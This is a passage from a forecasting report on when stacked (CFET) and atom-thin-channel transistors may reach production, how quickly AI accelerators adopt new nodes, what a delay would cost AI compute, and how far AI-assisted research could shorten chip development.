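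A manufacturer's announcement of which node will use CFETs is the most useful sign because it comes first. However, a company that designs its own chips can keep its choice private for longer. If no manufacturer has named a CFET node by the end of 2030, production by 2033 will look unlikely.

Work on design tools has at least begun. *IBM and Siemens collaborate to advance nanostack chip architecture* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in October that the two companies would research the design, simulation and lithography problems that must be solved before NanoStack can be manufactured. IBM also has a five-year programme with the equipment maker Lam Research, according to Tom's Hardware's *IBM and Lam Research team up on High NA EUV dry resist*. Research partnerships like these are weak evidence about timing because they don't commit any company to building a factory.

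### Atom-thin channels

Stacking transistors does not reduce the leakage that limits how short a silicon channel can be. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) explain in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that the channel must be well under 5 nm thick to keep the subthreshold swing below about 70 mV per decade with a gate shorter than 10 nm. Tunnelling is the other problem at such gate lengths.

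Two-dimensional materials could help with both problems. The leading candidates are compounds such as molybdenum disulfide, which forms stable sheets three atoms thick. Electrons tunnel through these materials less readily than through silicon because the band gap (the energy an electron needs to become free to move) is larger and the electrons behave as if they were heavier.

Wong and colleagues say most of the obstacles to atom-thin channels are in manufacturing. Growing good films can take temperatures above 800°C, so engineers often grow them elsewhere, but transferring them to the wafer damages them. Metal contacts have too much resistance at the low voltages used in products. The p-type transistors are much weaker than the n-type ones. Manufacturers also can't dope the films the usual way, by firing ions into them, because this wrecks a sheet three atoms thick.

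In June 2026 imec, TSMC and the lithography company ASML built n-type and p-type transistors with two-dimensional channels at a pitch of 50 nm on a 300 mm wafer, the size that leading factories use. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that 94% of the devices worked and that the team used standard production tools, with EUV lithography to print the gates. This is an advance in manufacturing, because earlier devices had often depended on methods no factory could adopt. But the gates were 28 nm long, slightly longer than those of Intel's first FinFETs in 2011. The result therefore does not test the argument for these materials, which depends on gates shorter than 10 nm.

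imec places two-dimensional channels at the end of its roadmap, in CFETs at the A2 generation around 2041. Wccftech's version has them in 2043. The record of new channel materials is poor, and a 20% chance of eventual adoption may already be generous. With that figure and the four-case base rate, a clock started in June 2026 gives about a 14% chance of production by 2041. Starting the clock then is generous too, since nobody has yet combined this manufacturing process with gates short enough to need it.

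## How much does a new transistor architecture change AI compute, and when?

Nvidia launched its first accelerator with FinFETs in 2016, five years after Intel began making FinFETs. AMD launched one with gate-all-around transistors in July 2026, four years after Samsung began making those. Both companies spent most of that time waiting for TSMC, which makes their chips. A three-year delay to stacked transistors would probably set AI compute back by a few months at recent growth rates, but by well over a year if shortages of power or factory capacity had slowed growth.

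### From node to accelerator

Most AI accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. Nvidia announced the P100, the first GPU of its Pascal generation, on 5 April 2016. Nvidia's earlier data-centre GPUs used TSMC's 28 nm planar transistors (Smith, 2016, *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator*), while the P100 used TSMC's 16 nm FinFETs. The Register's *Nvidia's Tesla P100 has 15 billion transistors, 21TFLOPS* (2016) reported that the chip was already in volume production but servers containing it were not due until early 2017.

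The table lists later accelerators alongside the year TSMC began volume production of each node family. Most of the Nvidia node information comes from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU*.

| Accelerator | Year | TSMC node | Node family in production | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 (Pascal) | 2016 | 16 nm, FinFET | 2014–2015 | 1–2 |
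| Nvidia V100 (Volta) | 2017 | 12 nm, a refined 16 nm | 2014–2015 | 2–3 |
| Nvidia A100 (Ampere) | 2020 | 7 nm, FinFET | 2018 | 2 |
| Nvidia H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | 5 nm, FinFET | 2020 | 2 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 | 4NP, a refined 5 nm | 2020 | 4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm, FinFET | 2022 | 4 |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | N2, gate-all-around | 2025 | under 1 |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 (planned) | A16, gate-all-around (expected) | 2026 (planned) | about 2 |

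Nvidia has been moving to new nodes more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* confirms that Rubin uses TSMC's 3 nm process, so Nvidia's first gate-all-around GPU could be Rubin Ultra in 2027. Wccftech lists an improved N2 node for Rubin Ultra, but with a question mark. If Rubin Ultra does not use gate-all-around transistors, the first Nvidia GPU to do so will probably be Feynman. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote* says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed A16 for Feynman, but five months later IT之家's *消息称英伟达下一代 GPU“Feynman”使用台积电A16制程* (2026) still described that node as an industry expectation.

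AMD moved to 2 nm before Nvidia this time, and gives 23 July 2026 as the launch date of its MI455X, about nine months after N2 entered volume production. Tom's Hardware's *AMD will beat Nvidia to launching AI GPUs on the cutting-edge 2nm* notes that AMD had never before used a leading-edge node for an AI GPU. The MI455X's successor, the MI500, is due in 2027, also on a 2 nm node, according to TweakTown's *AMD confirms next-gen Instinct MI500 AI accelerator uses CDNA 6, TSMC 2nm* (2026). Google's plans are less clear, though it is reportedly interested in Samsung as a manufacturer.

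A forecast can therefore assume that AI accelerators will use a new architecture one to two years after TSMC starts producing it. If TSMC is the first to make CFETs, in 2036, accelerators with them should follow in 2037 or 2038. If another company is first and TSMC takes its usual three or four years to catch up, they might not appear until about 2040.

### Why accelerators come later

An accelerator is a bad first product for a new node because it is large. The P100 measured 610 mm², and Smith wrote that every other 16 nm chip of known size was at most a quarter as big. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the rate used earlier to illustrate Samsung's yields, about 5% of P100s would have no defects.

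Nvidia improved those odds by selling P100s with 56 of their 60 processing units switched on. Four units could therefore be faulty. If every defect fell in a different unit, the share of chips fit for sale would be the chance of four defects or fewer:

yield = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24)

Here λ, the average number of defects per chip, is 6.1 × 0.5 = 3.05, which gives a yield of 81%. The real figure would be lower, since some defects hit circuits that have no spare, but the example shows how a company can sell a very large chip before its factory's defect rate is very low. A high price also helps, and Smith suspected that Nvidia started with data-centre customers partly because of the profit margins there.

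Accelerator dies (separate pieces of silicon) have since reached the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* lists each of Rubin's two dies at around 800 mm². AMD assembles the MI455X from several dies and uses N2 only for those that do the arithmetic. The rest use 3 nm FinFETs. This limits how much of the product depends on the new transistor, and probably helped AMD adopt N2 early.

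Phone makers have also usually been first to get capacity on a new node. They need huge numbers of small processors and release new models every year. Apple's A9 phone processor, for example, was an early product of both Samsung's 14 nm and TSMC's 16 nm FinFET processes. Phone makers may be losing that priority, as IT之家 describes Nvidia as the largest customer for TSMC's advanced processes, and TSMC promotes its A16 process mainly for high-performance computing. If data-centre chips become the first product on a node, most of the remaining lag could disappear.

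### What each architecture delivered

Intel's figure of 37% faster switching for its first FinFETs applies only at low voltage. At high voltage, Bohr and Mistry show a gain of 18%. The power saving of more than 50% depends on running the new transistor at 0.2 volts less than the old one. Switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a cut from 0.9 to 0.7 volts, for example, would reduce it by 40%. The rest of the saving would have to come from other changes, such as the smaller circuits of the 22 nm node.

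TSMC's figures allow a better comparison because the company has reported the same measures for steps with and without a change of architecture. The table combines figures from AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node*, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips* and TSMC.

| Step | Transistor | Power at same speed | Speed at same power | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
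| 7 nm to 5 nm | FinFET to FinFET | −30% | +15% | – |
| 5 nm to N3E | FinFET to FinFET | −34% | +18% | about 1.3× |
| N3E to N2 | FinFET to gate-all-around | −25 to −30% | +10 to +15% | 1.15× |
| N2P to A16 | Gate-all-around, adding backside power | −15 to −20% | +8 to +10% | up to 1.10× |

N3E and N2P are improved versions of TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm nodes. TSMC's move to gate-all-around transistors gave slightly smaller gains than the two FinFET steps before it. Another FinFET generation might have given even smaller gains, but nobody outside TSMC can check, because it never sold a 2 nm FinFET process. A forecaster should expect a new architecture to continue the usual gains for another few nodes. Neither TSMC's numbers nor Intel's support adding a jump in the year it arrives.

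A 30% cut in power lets a data centre do 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as much computing with the same electricity. The gain is likely to be smaller for a whole accelerator, because memory chips and the links between chips also use power, and a new logic transistor does little to reduce their power use.

### Where the rest of the gains come from

Three pairs of accelerators show how much besides transistor architecture changes between generations. Each figure is the newer chip's value divided by the older one's, calculated from specifications in Smith, Nvidia and ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026). Vector arithmetic means ordinary calculations on lists of numbers.

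| | P100 against M40 | Rubin against Blackwell | MI455X against MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor change | Planar to FinFET | None | FinFET to gate-all-around |
| Number of transistors | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 32-bit vector arithmetic | 1.6 | 1.6 | about 2 |
| Fastest AI arithmetic | 3.1 | 5 (3.5 for training) | 4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.5 | nearly 3 | 2.9 |

Rubin improved about as much as the MI455X without any change of architecture. In both, AI arithmetic sped up far more than the number of transistors grew. One crude way to divide the credit is to take logarithms, which turn multiplied gains into sums:

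transistors' share = ln(growth in transistors) / ln(growth in AI arithmetic)

This gives 57% for the P100, 39% for the MI455X, and, for Rubin, 30% in inference (running a finished model) or 38% in training. Some of those extra transistors came from using more silicon per product, so the share due to better manufacturing is even smaller.

Much of the remainder comes from number formats. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits to multiply and less memory traffic to move. The P100 could pack two 16-bit calculations into a unit built for one 32-bit calculation, which doubled its speed. That doubling, multiplied by the 1.6-fold gain in 32-bit arithmetic, accounts for the whole 3.1-fold gain.

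Specialised circuits have mattered even more. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and a circuit built only for that can reuse each number it loads many times. AMD's specifications for the MI455X make it possible to separate the two effects within one chip:

- 16-bit vector arithmetic runs at 315 trillion operations a second.
- 16-bit matrix circuits raise that to 5,000 trillion, a factor of 16.
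- 8-bit numbers raise it to 20,100 trillion, another factor of 4.
- 4-bit numbers raise it to 40,300 trillion, a factor of 2.

Together, these design choices gave a 128-fold gain on the same node, far more than any architecture change has. Designers can't repeat this gain, because models lose accuracy if their numbers become too coarse, and only two halvings are left between four bits and one. Transistors may therefore account for more of the progress in the 2030s than they do now.

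Memory and packaging matter because a chip can't use its full arithmetic speed if data arrives too slowly. Nvidia mounted the P100 beside stacked memory chips on a shared silicon base, and it joins Rubin's two dies with a high-speed link so that they work as one GPU. Power use has risen as well. ServeTheHome lists the MI355X at up to 1,400 watts and says the MI455X probably uses more than 2,000. At 2,000 watts, the MI455X's fourfold gain in AI arithmetic over the MI355X would be a 2.8-fold gain per watt.

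Finally, companies have bought many more chips. Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Transistors per GPU grew about 1.27-fold a year between Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026, which is about a sixth of the growth in training compute on the same logarithmic measure. The rest came from better chip designs, larger purchases and longer training runs.

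Compute is only one source of better AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his colleague Sam McCandlish's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If competitive models can differ that much in training compute, a 30% change in compute per watt looks minor. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

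### Epoch AI's forecast of a plateau

An older forecast gave transistors a much larger role. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* used 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to predict when GPUs would stop improving. In outline, the model is

log(speed) = a + b × log(process size) + c × log(number of cores)

Epoch AI extended the past trends in process size (the node name in nanometres) and the number of cores (the chip's small calculating units) until each reached a limit. In its forecast, process size could not fall below roughly 0.7 nm, which it says is about the size of a single silicon atom, and the limit most likely lay between 0.7 nm and 3 nm. Once process size stopped shrinking, the number of cores could grow only until each core had the fewest transistors it could work with.

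Across 1,000 simulations, the median dates for reaching the two limits were 2030 and 2033. The model predicted that GPU performance would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second.

Accelerators have already entered that range. Rubin does 1.3 × 10¹⁴ vector operations a second and the MI455X does 3.15 × 10¹⁴, so two more doublings would take AMD's accelerators past the top of the range. That would not refute a physical limit, because both products contain several dies, but it would show that a limit on the transistor is a poor guide to the limit on the whole product.

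The weakest assumption is that process size tracks the transistor's dimensions. Node names are no longer measurements, as IBM's "0.7 nm" laboratory design shows, although Epoch AI defended using them because they had closely followed the transistor's smallest dimension. Gate pitch would have been a better variable. On imec's roadmap, gate pitch stops shrinking around 2030, the same year as Epoch AI's first limit, but cells keep getting smaller until at least 2038.

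Epoch AI acknowledged that its estimate left out three-dimensional chips, and its measure of speed excluded specialised matrix circuits. Together, these now provide much of the progress. It also cited higher estimates, including one from 2021 that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well chipmakers could stack dies.

### What a three-year delay would cost

Suppose CFETs cut power by 30% and electricity limits how many accelerators can run. Suppose also that CFETs could have entered production in 2033 and reached accelerators in 2034, but instead enter production in 2036, so no accelerator has them at the end of that year.

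If all chips would otherwise have used CFETs, the world has 0.7 times the compute it could have had, a shortfall of 30%. This is the worst case, because data centres keep chips for years and not every new chip would use the newest node. If CFET chips would have accounted for half of the total power consumed, compute without the delay would have been 0.5 + 0.5 / 0.7 = 1.21 times as large, and the shortfall is 18%.

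The shortfall can be converted into time:

months lost = 12 × ln(compute without delay / compute with delay) / ln(g)

g is the factor by which AI compute grows each year. The first row uses the 4.3-fold rate for training runs. Total AI compute may be growing more slowly, so the other rows use lower rates.

| Yearly growth in compute | Months lost, all chips affected | Months lost, half of power affected |
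|---|---|---|
| 4.3× | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 3× | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 2× | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| 1.5× | 10.6 | 5.7 |
| 1.25× | 19 | 10 |

If the world's AI compute triples each year, a year of growth changes it more than the delay does, since the delay removes less than a third of it. Uncertainty about next year's spending on chips therefore matters more to a forecast than uncertainty about the date of the CFET.

But growth that fast is unlikely to last until the mid-2030s, since tripling every year for ten years would multiply AI compute by about 59,000. Conditions during a CFET delay would probably be closer to those in the lower rows of the table, where the delay sets AI compute back by between half a year and a year and a half.

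The timing of a new transistor architecture would matter most if the electricity supply stopped growing. Compute could then grow only as fast as computing per watt, which might improve by just 25% a year. A new architecture would be one of the few ways to get more computing per watt.

A delay would also matter more if factory capacity were short. If stacking halved the area of logic, as in the upper end of Intel's estimate, a wafer would hold twice as much logic. Losing that gain would set compute back by 21 months at 1.5-fold growth a year. The real loss would be smaller, since memory and connections take up part of every chip and the extra manufacturing steps would reduce the number of wafers a factory can finish.

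If money is the limit on AI compute, the delay hardly matters. Where electricity and cooling make up 20% of an accelerator's lifetime cost, using 30% less of them cuts that cost by 6%. The same budget then buys about 6% more compute, which is about a month of growth when compute doubles every year. The gain would be smaller if CFET chips cost more to buy.

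## Could AI-driven research or rising difficulty change the interval?

AI could shorten the time from demonstration to volume production, but probably by less than half, because much of that time goes into processing wafers, testing them and equipping factories. If AI made 40% of a 12-year interval ten times faster, the whole interval would still last about 7.7 years. Chip research has also been getting harder, so some of the extra research effort from AI would only stop the interval from growing.

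### More researchers for each doubling

Doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated. They treat progress as a product:

growth in density = research productivity × number of researchers

If density keeps growing at the same rate while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper, puts the decline at about 6.8% a year. At that rate productivity halves roughly every ten years, so AI that doubled the research workforce would offset only a decade of rising difficulty.

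These figures describe density, and architecture changes may not get harder at the same rate. If they do get harder at that rate, a project started in 2023, the year of TSMC's first CFETs, would need about five times the research effort of one started in 1999 to finish equally fast (e^(0.068 × 24) = 5.1).

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* finds the result unsurprising. By its figures, chips had become 32 million times denser since 1970, while the number of researchers needed for a doubling had risen 25-fold, so each researcher was adding over a million times as much density as before. That is a fair objection to the idea that engineers are running out of ideas. But forecasters need to know how many researchers the next step will take, and that number has risen on either view.

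The record of architecture changes doesn't clearly show whether rising difficulty lengthens the interval. Gate-all-around transistors took longer than FinFETs to reach leading-edge chips, but the success of FinFETs explains much of the extra wait. The last stage, from a device made with up-to-date methods to first production, took five years for both. So far, the industry seems to have hired and spent enough to offset the rising difficulty.

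### Fewer companies and more expensive factories

The number of companies at the leading edge fell from more than 20 in 2001 to two, according to *Intel slipped—and its future now depends on making everyone else's chips*. The Hoover Institution counted three in 2023: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Three is the better count now because all of them sell gate-all-around chips.

A company can quickly drop out of leading-edge chipmaking. GlobalFoundries helped present stacked nanosheets in June 2017 and had planned early production of 7 nm chips for spring 2018. In August 2018 it stopped developing the 7 nm node, as Communications of the ACM reported, so it never put nanosheets into production.

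A smaller group of companies is less likely to include one that takes the risk early. If each company independently had a 5% chance of switching in a given year, the chance that at least one would switch that year is 64% with 20 companies and 14% with three. This calculation exaggerates the effect, since the companies watch each other and many of the 20 could never have afforded to go first. The three that remain also compete hard. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm-class products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's customers did.

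Cost is another reason to delay. Before 2 nm production began, the consultancy IBS estimated that a factory processing 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $28 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Spread over five years at full capacity, that is about $9,300 per wafer before materials, staff or research. IBS expected the full cost of a wafer to reach about $30,000, up from $20,000 at 3 nm. A manufacturer that has spent this much on nanosheet equipment will want to use it for several nodes, although a shortage of AI chips makes the next factory easier to finance.

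### What AI already speeds up

The clearest gain is in circuit design. OpenAI and Broadcom took Jalapeño, a chip for running trained AI models, from initial design to tape-out (sending the finished design to the factory) in nine months (OpenAI, 2026). They used OpenAI's models for parts of the work. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* says 18 to 24 months is normally considered fast. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, described running hundreds of AI agents overnight to verify the design, get signals to arrive on time and reduce the chip's area.

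Futurum Group also credits the packaging and networking technology that Broadcom had spent years developing, and notes that testing, yield and system integration still come after tape-out. OpenAI expected only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Faster design could shorten the one or two years that accelerators usually take to adopt a new node, but it does much less to shorten the years before that, when engineers are still working out how to make the transistor.

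Simulation is closer to that problem, and the speed-ups there are larger:

- TSMC runs chemistry simulations for new materials 50 times faster on average, according to NVIDIA (2026).
- Samsung cut a simulation of heat and warping from about a day to a minute or less, as 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 "엔비디아 AI로 반도체 시뮬레이션 4000배 가속"*, reported. An AI model predicts the temperature and deformation of small regions, and the software then combines them.
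- SK hynix trained a model to predict the shapes that etching will produce. NVIDIA's *Using AI Physics for Technology Computer-Aided Design Simulations* says models of this kind reduce hours of calculation to milliseconds.

Some of the gains that companies advertise as AI come from moving ordinary calculations to GPUs. SK hynix's 30-fold speed-up in heat analysis, for example, compares GPUs with a conventional processor running 32 threads. The same is true of much of the progress in computational lithography, which works out how to distort the pattern on a mask so that the light prints the intended shape. *엔비디아·지멘스, 차세대 AI 칩 노광 연산 최대 12배 가속… '칼리버·큐리소' 결합* (이, 2026) reports that NVIDIA and Siemens made this up to 12 times faster. NVIDIA's lithography software improved TSMC's cost or turnaround time by 20 to 50%. Whether a gain comes from AI or from GPUs hardly matters for a forecast, but only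 AI could also take over the decisions about what to simulate next.

The measured gains inside factories are smaller. Intel used AI agents to monitor important equipment for eight months, and the agents found signs of trouble 30% sooner (이, 2026, *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감*). One case saved about $7.5 million a year.

These models are hard to apply to a new architecture because little data exists for it. Kim Jung-hwan, a team leader at SK hynix, said that chipmakers adopt new tools and materials every year, which leaves much less time than in other industries to make a model accurate (박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI*). An etching process has five or more steps, with far more possible combinations than engineers can test on real wafers. SK hynix's answer is to train a model on a small amount of data and use it to generate more. That should work best for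 processes that resemble existing ones, so it should help CFETs more than atom-thin channels.

### Could better chips and better AI speed each other up?

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a loop in software. AI finds better algorithms, which let the same computers run more digital researchers, who then find even better algorithms. The loop speeds up if each doubling of total research effort produces more than one doubling of efficiency. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, estimated in March 2025 that the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one year.

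Forethought's researchers also describe a loop through chip technology, in which AI helps develop better chips and those chips run more AI. OpenAI makes a similar point about Jalapeño, saying that its current models are improving the hardware future models will use.

Bloom and colleagues' findings are encouraging for this loop, though they might seem to count against it. Density doubled about every two years, or grew roughly 35% a year, while research effort grew about 6.8% a year. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, and the loop requires only one.

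That ratio may well not hold in the 2030s, because it comes from decades when engineers could shrink every part of the transistor, and gate pitch is now close to its limit. Progress in those decades also required increasingly expensive machines and factories, not just research labour.

The slow pace of the chip loop is a bigger problem. A company can use a better algorithm immediately after testing it, but a better transistor has to wait for a new node, which takes TSMC five to seven years. High returns would make each turn of the loop valuable, but the next turn wouldn't start much sooner.

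### Which years can AI remove?

Suppose engineers run 200 simulations one after another, each taking a day, and check every tenth result on a wafer that takes two months to make. Cutting each simulation to a minute reduces the computing time from 200 days to a little over three hours, but the 20 wafer checks still take 40 months.

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a share p of an interval T can go s times faster and the rest cannot change, the new interval is

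T × (1 − p + p/s)

Intel's 12 years with the FinFET divide into about seven of research, two of choosing a technology for a node and three of development. The shares in this table are assumptions chosen to add up to 40% overall.

| Stage | Years | Share AI could compress | Years left after a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 7 | 50% | 3.85 |
| Choosing a technology for a node | 2 | 35% | 1.37 |
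| Development | 3 | 20% | 2.46 |
| Total | 12 | 40% | 7.68 |

AI can speed up reading, planning, simulation, circuit layout and the analysis of test results. Development has the lowest share of this work because it depends on repeatedly running wafers through the factory. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and if that takes three months, engineers get only 12 rounds of results in three years. AI could help them need fewer rounds by choosing better experiments, or test more variations in each round, but each round would still take three months.

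Reliability tests are also hard to shorten. Engineers already use heat and high voltage to produce years of wear in days or weeks, and harsher conditions can cause failures that would never happen in normal use. A company willing to risk money on the wrong machines and buildings can order them before the process is ready, but its suppliers still need time to build them.

The next table varies both assumptions for a 12-year interval.

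| Share AI could compress | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.8 years | 9.8 years | 9.6 years |
| 40% | 9.6 years | 7.7 years | 7.2 years |
| 60% | 8.4 years | 5.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 80% | 7.2 years | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |

Once AI makes the compressible work ten times faster, further speedups hardly shorten the interval. If that work makes up 40% of the interval, making it instant saves only another half a year, while raising its share to 60% saves more than two years. The best evidence of a shorter interval would therefore be fewer rounds of test wafers per node, or robots and machines that get wafers through the factory sooner, while another thousandfold gain in simulation would be weak evidence.

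### Before and after 2030

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. They define it as roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The biggest influence on their forecast was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

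That milestone concerns research on AI itself, and an AI that excels at it may have much less expertise in etching silicon. A second milestone in the forecast, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, is more relevant to chips. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, but even that system would have to wait for wafers to be processed.

If they are right, such AI will arrive too late to change the transistor in chips made before 2030. Those chips will use nanosheets, some with backside power, because the nodes due by then, such as TSMC's A14, are already in production or well into development. In the meantime, AI can improve circuit designs and yields, and better software can get more out of the same chips.

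The dates for CFETs are less settled. Suppose manufacturers would otherwise start production at the beginning of 2036, and AI speeds up research from the beginning of 2028. If AI made 40% of the work in those eight years ten times faster, the work would take 5.1 years and production would start in early 2033. The share is probably lower, since researchers have already done much of the early work. If it were 20%, production would start in mid-2034.

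This also changes the chance of seeing CFETs by 2033, which is 25% on the historical record if chipmakers adopt them at all. In the 40% case, manufacturers would do by the end of 2032 the work that would otherwise take until late 2035, so the chance rises to about 50%. A forecaster who thinks this acceleration is as likely as no acceleration would average the two chances and get about 38%.

AI could also delay the adoption of CFETs, because researchers would apply it to ordinary nanosheets too. Nanosheets already have factories, design tools and plenty of data. If AI extends them by another node or two, as strained silicon and high-k metal gates extended planar transistors, manufacturers may have a CFET ready by 2033 and still choose to wait.
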